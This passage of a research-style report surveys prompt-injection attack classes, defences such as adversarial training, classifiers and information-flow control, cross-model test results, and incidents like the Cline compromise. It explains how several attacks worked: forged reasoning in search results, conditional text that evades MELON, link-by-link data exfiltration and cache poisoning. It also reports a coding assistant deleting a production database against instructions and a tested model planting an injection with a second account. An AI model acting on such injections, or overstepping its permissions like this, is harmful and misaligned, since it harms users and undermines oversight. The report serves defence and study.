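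Greater capability therefore makes more split attacks possible, but it doesn't determine how often they succeed. Current models can already combine two simple fragments, so better reasoning may add little to that kind of attack. Training can still teach models to judge the combined result. Better reasoning is more of a concern for attacks that use long chains of subtle hints, which older models might not have followed at all.

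Fu and colleagues studied harmful requests from users, which are easier to recognise than many injections. Once a model has pieced together instructions for making a weapon, the content itself shows the harm. But copying invoices to an archive is ordinary office work, so better reasoning will expose the attack only if the agent also considers who supplied the address and whether that person had the authority to change it.

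### No known case in the wild

None of this research documents an attacker using compositional injection against real victims. GhostSplice was a controlled demonstration, and Franklin and colleagues treat the multi-agent version as mostly hypothetical.

Attackers have used a related technique, dividing up harmful work. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had used Claude to break a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. The hackers operated the agents themselves, so this was closer to mosaic prompts than to an injection against someone else's agent.

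The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the attacks don't happen, because the large web scans searched for known phrases, which a split attack doesn't need. Searching for matching pieces would be impractical without a way to narrow the search, since a billion pages form about 500 quadrillion pairs. A scan for cues could find crude attacks but would miss those that rely on ordinary references between messages.

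Many failed attempts would also go unrecorded. If the clerk's assistant reads only the email with the new archive address, nothing happens, and a company that later finds the email has little reason to record it as half of an attack.

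## How model hardening affects each class

Developers harden agents by training the model to ignore injected instructions. They also add software around the model that inspects text or limits what the agent can do.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a model learns from attacks that another program keeps improving against it. The instruction-hierarchy training described earlier did this for conflicts within a chat. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, extended it to agents that read outside content. GPT-Red is OpenAI's attacking model, and each round of its training works like this:

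1. The software picks an ordinary agent task and a model to defend. It also picks one place where the attacker may write, such as a search result, and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defending model, sees what happened and revises the draft. It then submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach.
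4. The software inserts the injection, and the defending model continues the task from that point.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the injected goal is achieved. The defender earns one if it ignores the injection and finishes the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded behaviour more likely in both models, and another round begins.

As in hierarchy training, the defender can't earn its reward just by refusing everything suspicious. With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks, while training against many made it look for each model's weaknesses.

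GPT-Red discovered attacks such as putting forged reasoning, like that described earlier, in a search result. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for training since GPT-5.2.

Google's process depends more on attacks that people find. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes how staff, automated tools and outside researchers report attacks, which a generator expands into many variants. Google retrains its detectors and the Gemini model on these variants, and measures each change by running simulated attacks with and without it. In urgent cases, it can block a pattern with a simple rule, which is faster than retraining.

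### Classifiers and information-flow control

A **classifier** is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, before the main model reads it or after the main model replies. It is easy to add because it doesn't require changing the main model. But an injection can look like ordinary office mail. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, one successful attack claimed that company policy required every calendar change to be logged by deleting a tracking file.

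**Information-flow control** limits the effects untrusted data can have, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. Das and colleagues used it to protect an assistant's memory. Chang and colleagues tested a related design, CaMeL, in which one model plans the work from trusted input, another processes untrusted data, and software checks each tool call against security policies.

Suppose the accounts clerk asks the assistant for a summary of today's mail. The plan contains a search and a summary, so a fake invoice can't add a step that forwards a contract, however persuasive it is. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoice, the plan includes a payment, and the account number has to come from the invoice. The software can flag that a stranger supplied the number and ask for approval, but it can't verify that the number is correct.

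This protection can make an agent much less useful. On the 40 rewritten test cases described earlier, seven attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna with no defence. With CaMeL, only one succeeded, but the agent completed only 11 of the 40 user tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove suspected instructions, three attacks succeeded and the agent completed 36 tasks. With a small classifier, three attacks also succeeded, but the agent completed only 16 tasks. The differences in security are too small to rank the three defences, but the differences in usefulness are large.

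### Success rates by model generation

Developers publish different kinds of results, so their own reports can't be compared directly. The best like-for-like comparison comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which tested four Gemini models and three open-weight models on the same 100 scenarios. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the booking tool's response contains an injected instruction to record someone's blood pressure and heart rate. The injected actions are deliberately harmless, because a model that is easy to redirect might still refuse a harmful action on safety grounds.

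The attacker is a group of 16 agents that share notes and their best attempts. The group gets up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first 150 attempts succeeded. The attacks were adaptive, and the Gemini models had no safeguards beyond their own training.

| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
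|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

Newer Gemini models were much more resistant, although 3.7 and 3.8 Flash were about equal. Argon may be more resistant partly because it is a frontier model rather than a Flash model. With all 320 attempts, the Argon attacker succeeded in 34% of the scenarios against Argon and at least 90% against each Flash model.

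The choice of attacker matters almost as much as the defending model. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 27% of scenarios when attacked by a copy of itself and 66% when attacked by Argon. Argon was better at disguising the injected action as a step the user's task depended on. It also did better when it could learn from earlier scenarios. When it started with no list of strategies but recorded each success, it succeeded in 95% of scenarios against 3.8 Flash.

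Kurakin and colleagues also cite a Google report in which recent Gemini models had an attack success rate below 1% on attacks transferred from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. This is compatible with attackers breaking 34% of scenarios within 320 attempts each. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of 0.13% would be enough.

SecurityWeek reports that in an earlier Google comparison, which used a different test, an adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

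OpenAI's series starts with GPT-5.3. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack each model in scenarios from the same public competition, with system-level safeguards off. The average success rate per attempt fell with each generation and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. These scenarios were not part of the training, but GPT-5.6 had trained on other GPT-Red attacks, so a different attacker might do better. On harder attacks and tasks kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The figures given earlier for GPT-6 Astra come from a different automated test and can't be added to this series.

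VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 across 129 browser environments, before safeguards were applied. Opus 5, as noted earlier, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The matching number suggests that both tests used the same set, but the drop reflects a more resistant model only if the attacker and safeguards were also the same. VentureBeat warns against comparing the 31.5% with OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963, which measured resistance to known attacks in one setting.

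### Why reported robustness can be misleading

The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 published defences they tested and worked against every main type. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive ones 96%. StruQ, another training defence, failed in every case. The adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three classifiers and 71% of the time against a fourth.

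A defence called MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If both runs make the same tool call, the outside content probably caused it. The adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. With that knowledge, the attacker added an instruction to behave normally if the task was only to summarise, and success rose to 95%. Chang and colleagues found the same weakness with 40 conditional attacks. Eight succeeded against MELON, one more than with no defence.

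Nasr and colleagues point out that training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed in image recognition. Models there became meaningfully more robust only when the training kept searching for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. GPT-Red's design follows this approach, which is a good reason to expect better results from it than from StruQ, but also a reason to doubt that the improvement extends to attacks outside its training.

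The January 2026 study by Li and colleagues suggests that models trained on fixed examples may learn to rely on superficial cues. Defended models rejected harmless questions because they came late in a prompt, and they reacted to words that often appear in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override". Adding one such word to a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50%. On unfamiliar topics, accuracy fell by up to 40%. The study measures wrongly rejected requests, not successful attacks, and covers two older families of open models. Still, a model that relies on such cues could miss an attack that avoids them.

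### Later defences

Some researchers have responded by making narrower claims. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new training method, claims robustness only against fixed attacks. It also reports tests with an automated adaptive attacker, but in most configurations the attacker never received any reward and so had nothing to learn from. The paper therefore does not count these results as evidence of robustness.

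*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that defences that do well on fixed tests can fail once an attacker optimises against them. It used 420 cases for the fixed tests but a vulnerable subset of 40 for the adaptive ones, so part of the gap between the two sets of results comes from the choice of cases.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, but only for a narrow problem, because a filter can look for a password that the operator already knows but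 has no similar way to recognise a payment to the wrong supplier.

Controls on actions have had less adaptive testing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for CaMeL and similar systems in which the attacker knows the security rules and can try to fake the origin of data, persuade the user to approve an action, or extract information through side effects of the rules. According to the paper, it is not yet known whether these defences would keep attack success rates near zero against a strong attacker.

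### Which protection covers which class

| Class | Adversarial training | Classifiers and filters | Information-flow control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Large measured improvement | Can catch familiar attacks and known secrets | Little help, because the attacker is the trusted user |
| Indirect | Large measured improvement | Catch crude attacks but miss plausible requests | Blocks unauthorised actions but not false information |
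| Stored | Doesn't cover attacks through trusted memory files in GPT-Red's setup | Can check text before the agent saves it | Works if saved text keeps its untrusted label |
| Compositional | Mostly outside GPT-Red's setup | Can miss pieces when checking each input separately | Should work if every piece keeps its label |

Training has helped most with **direct injection**. Wallace and colleagues report that resistance to attacks using fake reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. A planner that takes its instructions from the user offers little protection when the user is the attacker. Ordinary access controls suit this class better, as with the medical assistant.

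Information-flow control is best suited to **indirect injection**, but it depends on labelling sources correctly. Chang and colleagues describe an attack hidden in a legitimate add-on for Claude. The system treated the add-on's text as trusted because the user had installed it. An attacker can also change what the agent reports without changing its actions, for example by making it summarise a $500 invoice as a $50 one. CaMeL can't rule this out, because the user requested a summary.

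With **stored injection**, the payload may return from a place the model has learned to trust. GPT-Red could change search results and ordinary files but not privileged ones such as Codex's AGENTS.md. That restriction is realistic for an attacker's first step, but an agent can copy a payload into a privileged file itself, as GPT-5.2 did in the experiment described earlier. Training on GPT-Red's attacks therefore doesn't directly teach a model to question instructions in its own memory, so developers also need to control what the agent writes there.

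GPT-Red usually edits a single tool response, so its training rarely includes **compositional injections** with pieces from separate sources. Some resistance may still carry over, since GPT-5.6 Luna never followed instructions split across tool outputs in the "Divide and Inject" experiment. Information-flow control can block these attacks without recognising how the pieces fit together. If both emails about the clerk's archive come from outside, the new address stays untrusted when the agent combines them, and the software can stop the agent from sending the invoice there. This follows from the design, but none of the tests above measured it.

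### Do attackers move to less protected classes?

According to the displacement argument, attackers will switch to stored and compositional injections as models get better at resisting ordinary direct and indirect ones. This argument depends on the assumptions that attackers notice their old methods failing and that switching to another class of injection takes less effort than finding an easier victim.

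During GPT-Red's training, too, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, and then the attacker found another. Damianakis and Psounis report that entrants in LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack an email assistant, favoured techniques that standard benchmarks test too little. Both results concern how attackers word an injection. An attacker who switches to stored injection also needs a target with memory, and one who switches to compositional injection needs to get several pieces to the agent.

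Nobody has shown such a shift between classes outside the laboratory. The web scans described earlier found mostly crude, single-piece instructions, and no known attack on real victims used compositional injection. The marketing prompts that Microsoft found use memory, but a company would prefer memory for getting repeated recommendations even if ordinary injection still worked perfectly.

For now, attackers may find it easier to target systems with less hardened models. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the three open-weight models failed in at least 91% of scenarios against every attacker shown, even though they perform well on general benchmarks. Attackers have little reason to plant instructions in memory or split them into pieces instead, unless they want a particular company's documents.

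Even if hardening pushed all attackers to switch to stored or compositional attacks, fewer attacks would succeed, because these have extra steps that can fail. In a June 2025 post, Google argued that its layered defences force attackers to use methods that take more resources or are easier to detect. That is plausible, but the post doesn't measure the effect on real attackers.

A good test would compare attempts of each class against one product before and after an update that made its model more resistant. It would also need the same figures for a similar product without the update, because attackers might be changing their methods anyway. Existing counts of web pages and forum posts can't provide this comparison.

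### Can developers eliminate prompt injection?

Damianakis and Psounis describe broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but cannot, in practice, solve it. They report that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both taken this position publicly since late 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Red paper still described robustness as "far from solved". Google's view is similar. Gavish says developers cannot solve the problem and move on, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it aims to make attacks harder and more resource-intensive.

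The two papers differ more on how better models will affect the balance between attackers and defenders. Wallace and colleagues hope for a cycle in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, which then helps make the next model more robust. Kurakin and colleagues warn that criminals could also use more capable models to write attacks, and they recommend several layers of defence instead of relying on training alone.

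Their table allows a rough comparison of progress in attack and defence. When each Gemini model attacked a copy of itself, the attack succeeded in 83% of scenarios with 3.6 Flash, 18% with 3.7 Flash, 27% with 3.8 Flash and 13% with Argon. Defence improved greatly between 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, but the later differences are small for a test with 100 scenarios. The figures suggest that defence has kept up with attack since 3.7 Flash, but not that it has moved decisively ahead.

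Researchers who favour design-level guarantees, such as information-flow control, want security to depend less on this contest. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that even the strongest of these guarantees apply only to control over actions and data. The model can still confuse instructions with information.

Geng and colleagues identify a case that may be fundamentally hard to prevent, in which the attacker and the user want the agent to do the same kind of task. If the user asks a question and the attacker's document supplies a false answer, the injection becomes ordinary disinformation. Software can keep the clerk's assistant from paying a fake invoice without approval, but someone still has to check the invoice against a source the attacker doesn't control to know that it is fake.

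## How new tools and permissions affect each class

Developers can train a model to follow fewer injected instructions and, in the same update, connect it to more accounts. The training makes each injection less likely to succeed, but the new connections raise exposure because outsiders can put more text in front of the agent or because the agent can do more after reading it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from harmful output to harmful action. An agent with tools may open a file, retrieve a password or move money before anyone reviews the action.

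### What each ability adds

Browsing and email mainly give attackers more places to put text, while code execution and payments increase what a successful injection can do. Memory lets injected text persist. Connecting an agent to other agents gives injected text more ways to reach it, since an agent that reads nothing from outside may still receive a message from one that does.

| New ability | Direct | Indirect | Stored | Compositional |
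|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing and email | Little change | More places to plant text | More outside text that the agent might save | More places to put the pieces |
| Code execution and payments | Users can misuse the operator's access | Planted text can trigger actions as well as false answers | A delayed action can do more damage | The combined instruction can do more damage |
| Memory | Users can plant rules for later sessions | An attack can become stored | This class becomes possible | Pieces can arrive weeks apart |
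| Other agents | Users may reach agents behind the first one | Text can reach agents that outsiders can't contact | One agent's notes can enter another's memory | Agents can merge pieces from separate reports |

Some tools belong in more than one row. A payment tool lets the agent spend money, but it also returns text, such as the message attached to a transfer, which a stranger may have written. Zhang and colleagues count more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. Each gives an agent new actions and may also return text to it.

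Permissions matter even for direct injection. In June 2026, hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link each account to a new email address. Willison thinks this hardly qualifies as prompt injection, because the hackers just made a request that the bot had the power to grant. The bot could not have done this damage without access to account recovery. Instruction-hierarchy training would not have helped much unless the operator had written a rule against such requests.

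### One email under three sets of permissions

Suppose a stranger sends the accounts clerk's assistant an email containing a hidden instruction to send the current supplier contract to an outside address and to send future contracts there too. The model and the email are the same in each row below, and the assistant follows the instruction as far as its permissions allow.

| What the assistant may do | What happens |
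|---|---|
| Read and summarise mail | The summary may be wrong or may urge the clerk to send the contract, but the assistant can't send it |
| Also send mail | The attacker receives one contract |
| Also save notes and pass tasks to a purchasing agent | The attacker receives the contract and later ones, and the purchasing agent may start using the address too |

The first row assumes that the software doesn't load outside images or links in the assistant's replies, which was how EchoLeak got data out.

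Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stranger sends this email to 1,000 companies and 1% of the assistants follow it. If the assistants can only summarise, they produce ten bad summaries. If they can send mail, the stranger gets ten contracts. If they also have memory, and each saved address diverts one more contract a month for six months, the stranger gets 70. Training that halved the success rate would reduce this to 35, still more than three times the ten contracts the stranger got before the assistants had memory.

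Permissions also affect how secure a model looks in a test. If testers count an attack as successful only when a contract reaches the attacker, the attack success rate is 0% for the first assistant and 1% for the second, although the model responds to the email in the same way in both. The rate therefore describes an agent with particular tools, and a developer who adds a tool needs to measure it again.

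### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. The clerk's assistant has all three as soon as it can send mail, because the inbox contains both the company's secrets and strangers' messages.

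He argues that the outgoing channel is the easiest to restrict without making the agent far less useful. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that became available to many accounts in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests with ordinary software, so the limit still applies if the model follows injected instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still reach the model and make its answers wrong.

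Meta proposed a similar limit, the "Agents Rule of Two". Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* explains that an agent may have at most two of the three properties unless a person approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing data or systems as well as communicating externally, so the rule also covers some kinds of damage other than theft.

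Under the Rule of Two, the clerk could run three assistants without approving each action. One could read outside mail and contracts but not send anything. Another could read contracts and write to colleagues but not read outside mail. A third could answer strangers' questions using only public information.

These limits can be hard to apply in practice because it isn't always clear which properties an agent has. As EchoLeak showed, an agent can send data out by requesting a web address. Ayush Paul used this against Anthropic's Claude, which holds memories of the user's past conversations. Anthropic had blocked Claude from building its own web addresses, but Claude could still follow links on a page it had opened. Paul's site offered one link for each letter of the alphabet and a false explanation of why an AI assistant had to spell out the user's name. Each link Claude followed revealed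 one letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping Claude from following links on pages it had opened.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a similar problem. It could email users at their own address without approval, and these messages could contain images from outside servers. Opening a message could therefore send private download links to an attacker, even though the communication appeared to be internal.

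Memory and other agents create another gap, because both limits are usually easiest to check one agent and one session at a time. Suppose an assistant reads strangers' mail on Monday, with no access to contracts, and saves a note. On Friday, it works with contracts and can send mail, but reads nothing from outside. Each session has only two of the properties, but the note can still influence what the assistant does on Friday. The same can happen when two agents share a task. Information-flow control can close the gap if its labels for untrusted data carry over to saved notes and messages between agents.

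The Rule of Two also relies on people to catch harmful actions. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid participants using a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it. Anthropic says its auto mode, in which a second model checks each action, would have blocked 89% of these commands. The company was promoting auto mode, and a single test command doesn't show how people behave when they expect an attack. Still, the low refusal rate is a good reason not to treat an approval button as strong protection.

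Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against indirect injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded across 72 scenarios with three recent Claude models. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% if every attempt were an independent sample of real attacks, or 4% if repeated attempts on a scenario added no information.

In late August 2026, Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Claude Code downloaded an archive and ran code that unexpectedly loaded a malicious file from the archive. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, since Claude never followed a malicious instruction. The case is consistent with the result of zero in 720, but it shows that an agent with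 broad permissions can cause harm even when it resists injected text. Willison and Rehberger both recommend running coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses they can reach.

Lists of approved commands offer less protection than they appear to. Snowflake's Cortex coding agent could run the command for displaying a file without asking permission, but an injection in a GitHub project's description hid a second command inside the approved one, and the second command downloaded and ran malware. Help Net Security describes a related flaw in Cursor, a coding tool. An attacker could alter the agent's environment so that an approved command ran code the attacker chose, and the approval made the attack easier.

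### Spread from agent to agent

A worm is an attack that copies itself to new victims. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, a worm that spreads through prompt injection. They tested it on email assistants in a laboratory and did not infect real users. A malicious email contained text that made an assistant include the same text in its replies, so an assistant that received a reply could pass the text on again.

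In a July 2026 demonstration, Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document that a user then gave to Microsoft's Copilot for Word as source material. Copilot could alter the document the user was writing and copy the hidden instructions into it. If someone then used that document as a source, the instructions could take effect again, even if the original source was gone. Willison notes that Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before publication, but no mitigation covered every form of the attack.

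The attack is indirect, but deleting the attacker's document doesn't remove copies of its instructions in other documents. If those copies enter an agent's knowledge base, the attack becomes stored. People still have to reuse the documents for it to spread, so it spreads more slowly than it would between agents that answer each other's email automatically.

Whether such a worm grows depends on how many new carriers each document produces:

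new carriers per document = later documents drafted from it × chance that each one picks up the instructions.

If staff use a template for 20 later documents, with a 10% chance of copying the injection each time, it produces two new carriers on average. If people reuse those just as often, the next rounds produce four and then eight. A memo that someone reuses once produces 0.1 carriers on average, so the attack soon dies out. Hardening can therefore have an unusually large effect. If it reduced the chance of copying from 10% to 4%, each template would produce 0.8 new carriers on average, and the attack would shrink with each round.

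These figures are invented, since neither demonstration gives a rate of spread in ordinary offices. A company's most reused documents matter most, but they may also be the hardest for an outsider to alter.

### The attack on Cline

In February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, after the project began using an AI agent to sort reports from the public. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, writes in *Clinejection* that Cline's maintainers added the agent on December 21, 2025. It ran with broad privileges in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects.

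The agent used Claude Code and started whenever someone opened an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request. Its prompt included the issue's title, so anyone with a GitHub account could put text in the prompt. The agent could also run commands on the machine running the job. According to Willison's summary of Khan's findings, an attacker could write a title that looked like an error message, with an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The package could then run any code the attacker wanted.

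This job didn't have the credentials for releasing new versions of Cline, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the nightly job that did. GitHub removes old cache entries when the total exceeds 10 gigabytes. An attacker could fill the cache with junk, wait for the real files to disappear and put malicious ones in their place. When the nightly job loaded them, the attacker could steal its release credentials. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, from the security vendor Grith, lists credentials for three software marketplaces.

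Khan found the problem in late December and reported it privately. He published it on February 9, 2026, and Cline removed the agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown attacker exploited the same flaw eight days later. Grith adds that a botched credential replacement made matters worse.

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, reports that at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, a software distribution service. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. GitHub's advisory, reproduced by Miggo, confirms that the rest of the package matched the previous version. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the unauthorised one as withdrawn seven minutes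 later.

The harm was small compared with what the attacker could have done with the same access, such as delivering a program that stole passwords from everyone who installed the update. OpenClaw is not malicious, and according to the AI Incident Database, Cline found no evidence that user data was exposed. The figure of 4,000 machines in Grith's title is hard to interpret without knowing how many were developers' computers and how many were automated systems.

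By this report's definitions, the injection was indirect, and all of it could fit in a single issue title. The malicious cache persisted, but the attack was not a stored injection because the cache held code for a computer to run rather than instructions for a model. Snyk points out that each technique was already well understood and that the combination made the attack notable.

The case also shows a weakness in counting an agent's properties. The agent read untrusted text and could reach the internet, but it had no access to the most valuable secrets, so on a narrow reading it could have passed the Rule of Two. The danger came from a shared cache that nobody would normally list among the agent's permissions. Giving the job its own cache would have blocked this route, however often the model followed injected instructions.

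### What advisories and incidents can show

Help Net Security summarises OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a 2026 report on agent security. Of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents. OWASP also links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of risks for agents. The projects with the most published security advisories were:

| Project | Advisories |
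|---|---|
| n8n, a platform for automating workflows | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

None of these figures measures how often attackers use prompt injection. The first is a share of projects, and "six of ten" is a count of categories. The advisories can concern any security flaw, including ordinary programming errors.

A simple product shows how researchers' attention affects the count:

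published advisories = existing flaws × share that someone finds × share of those that the project publishes.

Suppose one project has 100 flaws and researchers find 20% of them, while another has 50 flaws and attracts enough attention for researchers to find 40%. If both projects publish every flaw found, each has 20 advisories, although the second has half as many flaws. A project with no advisories may be secure, or perhaps nobody has checked it.

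Adoption raises the number of advisories because a popular product attracts more researchers and gives attackers more victims. Advisories can therefore increase alongside the real risk, but their number doesn't measure that risk. Frequent releases make the count harder to interpret, since each release can fix old flaws or introduce new ones before anyone has finished reviewing the last. Seven projects in OWASP's survey release updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours.

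For its other 2026 ranking, which covers risks to language-model applications in general, OWASP compared expert opinion with recorded incidents. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that practitioners again ranked prompt injection first in August, although it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone.

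OWASP explains the low count by saying that security teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clear cases reach public databases. This may be partly true, but other explanations fit equally well. Attackers may rarely use injection, victims may not notice it, or a database may record a leak without identifying the text that caused it. A low count isn't evidence of high risk unless other evidence rules out the simplest explanation, that attacks are uncommon. The first-place ranking therefore mainly reflects experts' judgment of what could happen.

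Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third. In a statement accompanying the OWASP (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said this was where expert judgment most clearly matched the incident record. His company sells agent security, but the finding makes sense because broad permissions cause harm even without an attacker. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database after being told to change nothing. An attacker could have used the same permission by injecting an instruction.

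### Google's forecast

Google forecast in April 2026 that indirect injection would grow in scale and sophistication, mainly for economic reasons. These attacks used to be difficult, and a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. More capable systems are now more valuable targets, and attackers are starting to automate their work with agents, which makes attempts cheaper.

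A simple version of the attacker's decision is to make an attempt when

success rate × value of a success > cost of an attempt.

If the value of a successful attack rises tenfold and the cost of attacking halves, the success rate would have to fall to a twentieth of its former level to keep the ratio of expected return to cost unchanged. Google considers the value, the cost and the agent's ability to finish the task, but doesn't say how much hardening will reduce the chance that the agent follows the injected text at all. The tests of recent models described earlier suggest that hardening can reduce it a lot, at least for the best-protected systems.

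Good evidence supports the premise about value. The Cline agent only sorted bug reports, yet an attacker could use it to reach every user who installed the next update. Developers are also giving agents more freedom. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans from August 14, 2026, so many users no longer approve each action themselves. But an agent can be valuable to its owner without being equally valuable to an attacker, because a well-designed sandbox can let it do useful work on a project while keeping it away from credentials.

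Evidence also suggests that automation is reducing the effort that attacks require, though most of it concerns hacking in general. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese group using agents to search for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. The report also describes criminals planning mass attacks with a previously unknown software flaw that they had probably discovered with AI.

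A more direct example comes from an accident during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026. The institute had given agents internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. Willison reports that in the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted a real software project unrelated to its task. It hid a prompt injection in a GitHub issue to attack other coding agents and used a second account to vouch for its malicious code. The attempts failed. The incident shows that an agent can write and place injections with little human work, but it happened under unusual conditions and isn't evidence of how often criminals do this.

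The forecast fits stored injection better than compositional injection. An attacker can benefit many times from one successful stored injection, so memory makes the attack more valuable without adding much work. Compositional injection takes more work because it requires extra steps. Google based its forecast on public web pages, which provide no direct evidence about either class, and the 32% rise it reported over three months has the weaknesses described earlier.

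### Why injection might grow more slowly

Easier automation also helps attackers with methods other than prompt injection. If agents make it easier to write phishing emails and find software flaws, criminals could do that instead. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that attackers had not found a breakthrough against the core security of frontier models and were mostly using familiar supply-chain methods, such as hiding malicious code in popular packages.

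In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, which connects applications to different language models, and people downloaded them nearly 47,000 times in about three hours. Help Net Security attributes the attack to an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw, while Google attributes it to TeamPCP, a criminal group that claimed responsibility. Both could be right if the group used the bot, but the two accounts support different conclusions about how much of the work AI did. Google's attribution has stronger backing because its incident-response company, Mandiant, helped victims. Neither Help Net Security nor Google identifies prompt injection as how the attackers got in.

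An attacker who controls a tool may not need prompt injection. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, a tool server whose publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding a line of code that stole data. The code didn't depend on a model following an instruction, so it was more reliable than an injection payload that succeeds 1% of the time.

Developers can also narrow permissions, and the best-documented flaws often have specific fixes. Anthropic removed the link-following that Paul exploited, and Cline stopped relying on a long-lived publishing token. OWASP has taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to enforce limits on agents while they run. Narrower permissions also reduce accidental damage, so companies have a reason to adopt them even if they don't expect an attack. But people buy agents to save effort, and each restriction gives some of the work back to them.

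Confirmed losses also remain limited. Willison predicted that 2026 would bring a disaster for coding agents comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In May he noted that it hadn't happened, and in August he said he would like to be wrong. The attack on Cline came close to such a disaster, but the program the attacker installed was harmless.

The lack of a disaster is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but companies that skip a precaution without consequences could come to see it as unnecessary. Rehberger warns of this "normalization of deviance". If companies give agents more access after each month without a disaster, the damage a single injection can do will grow, even while few attacks succeed.
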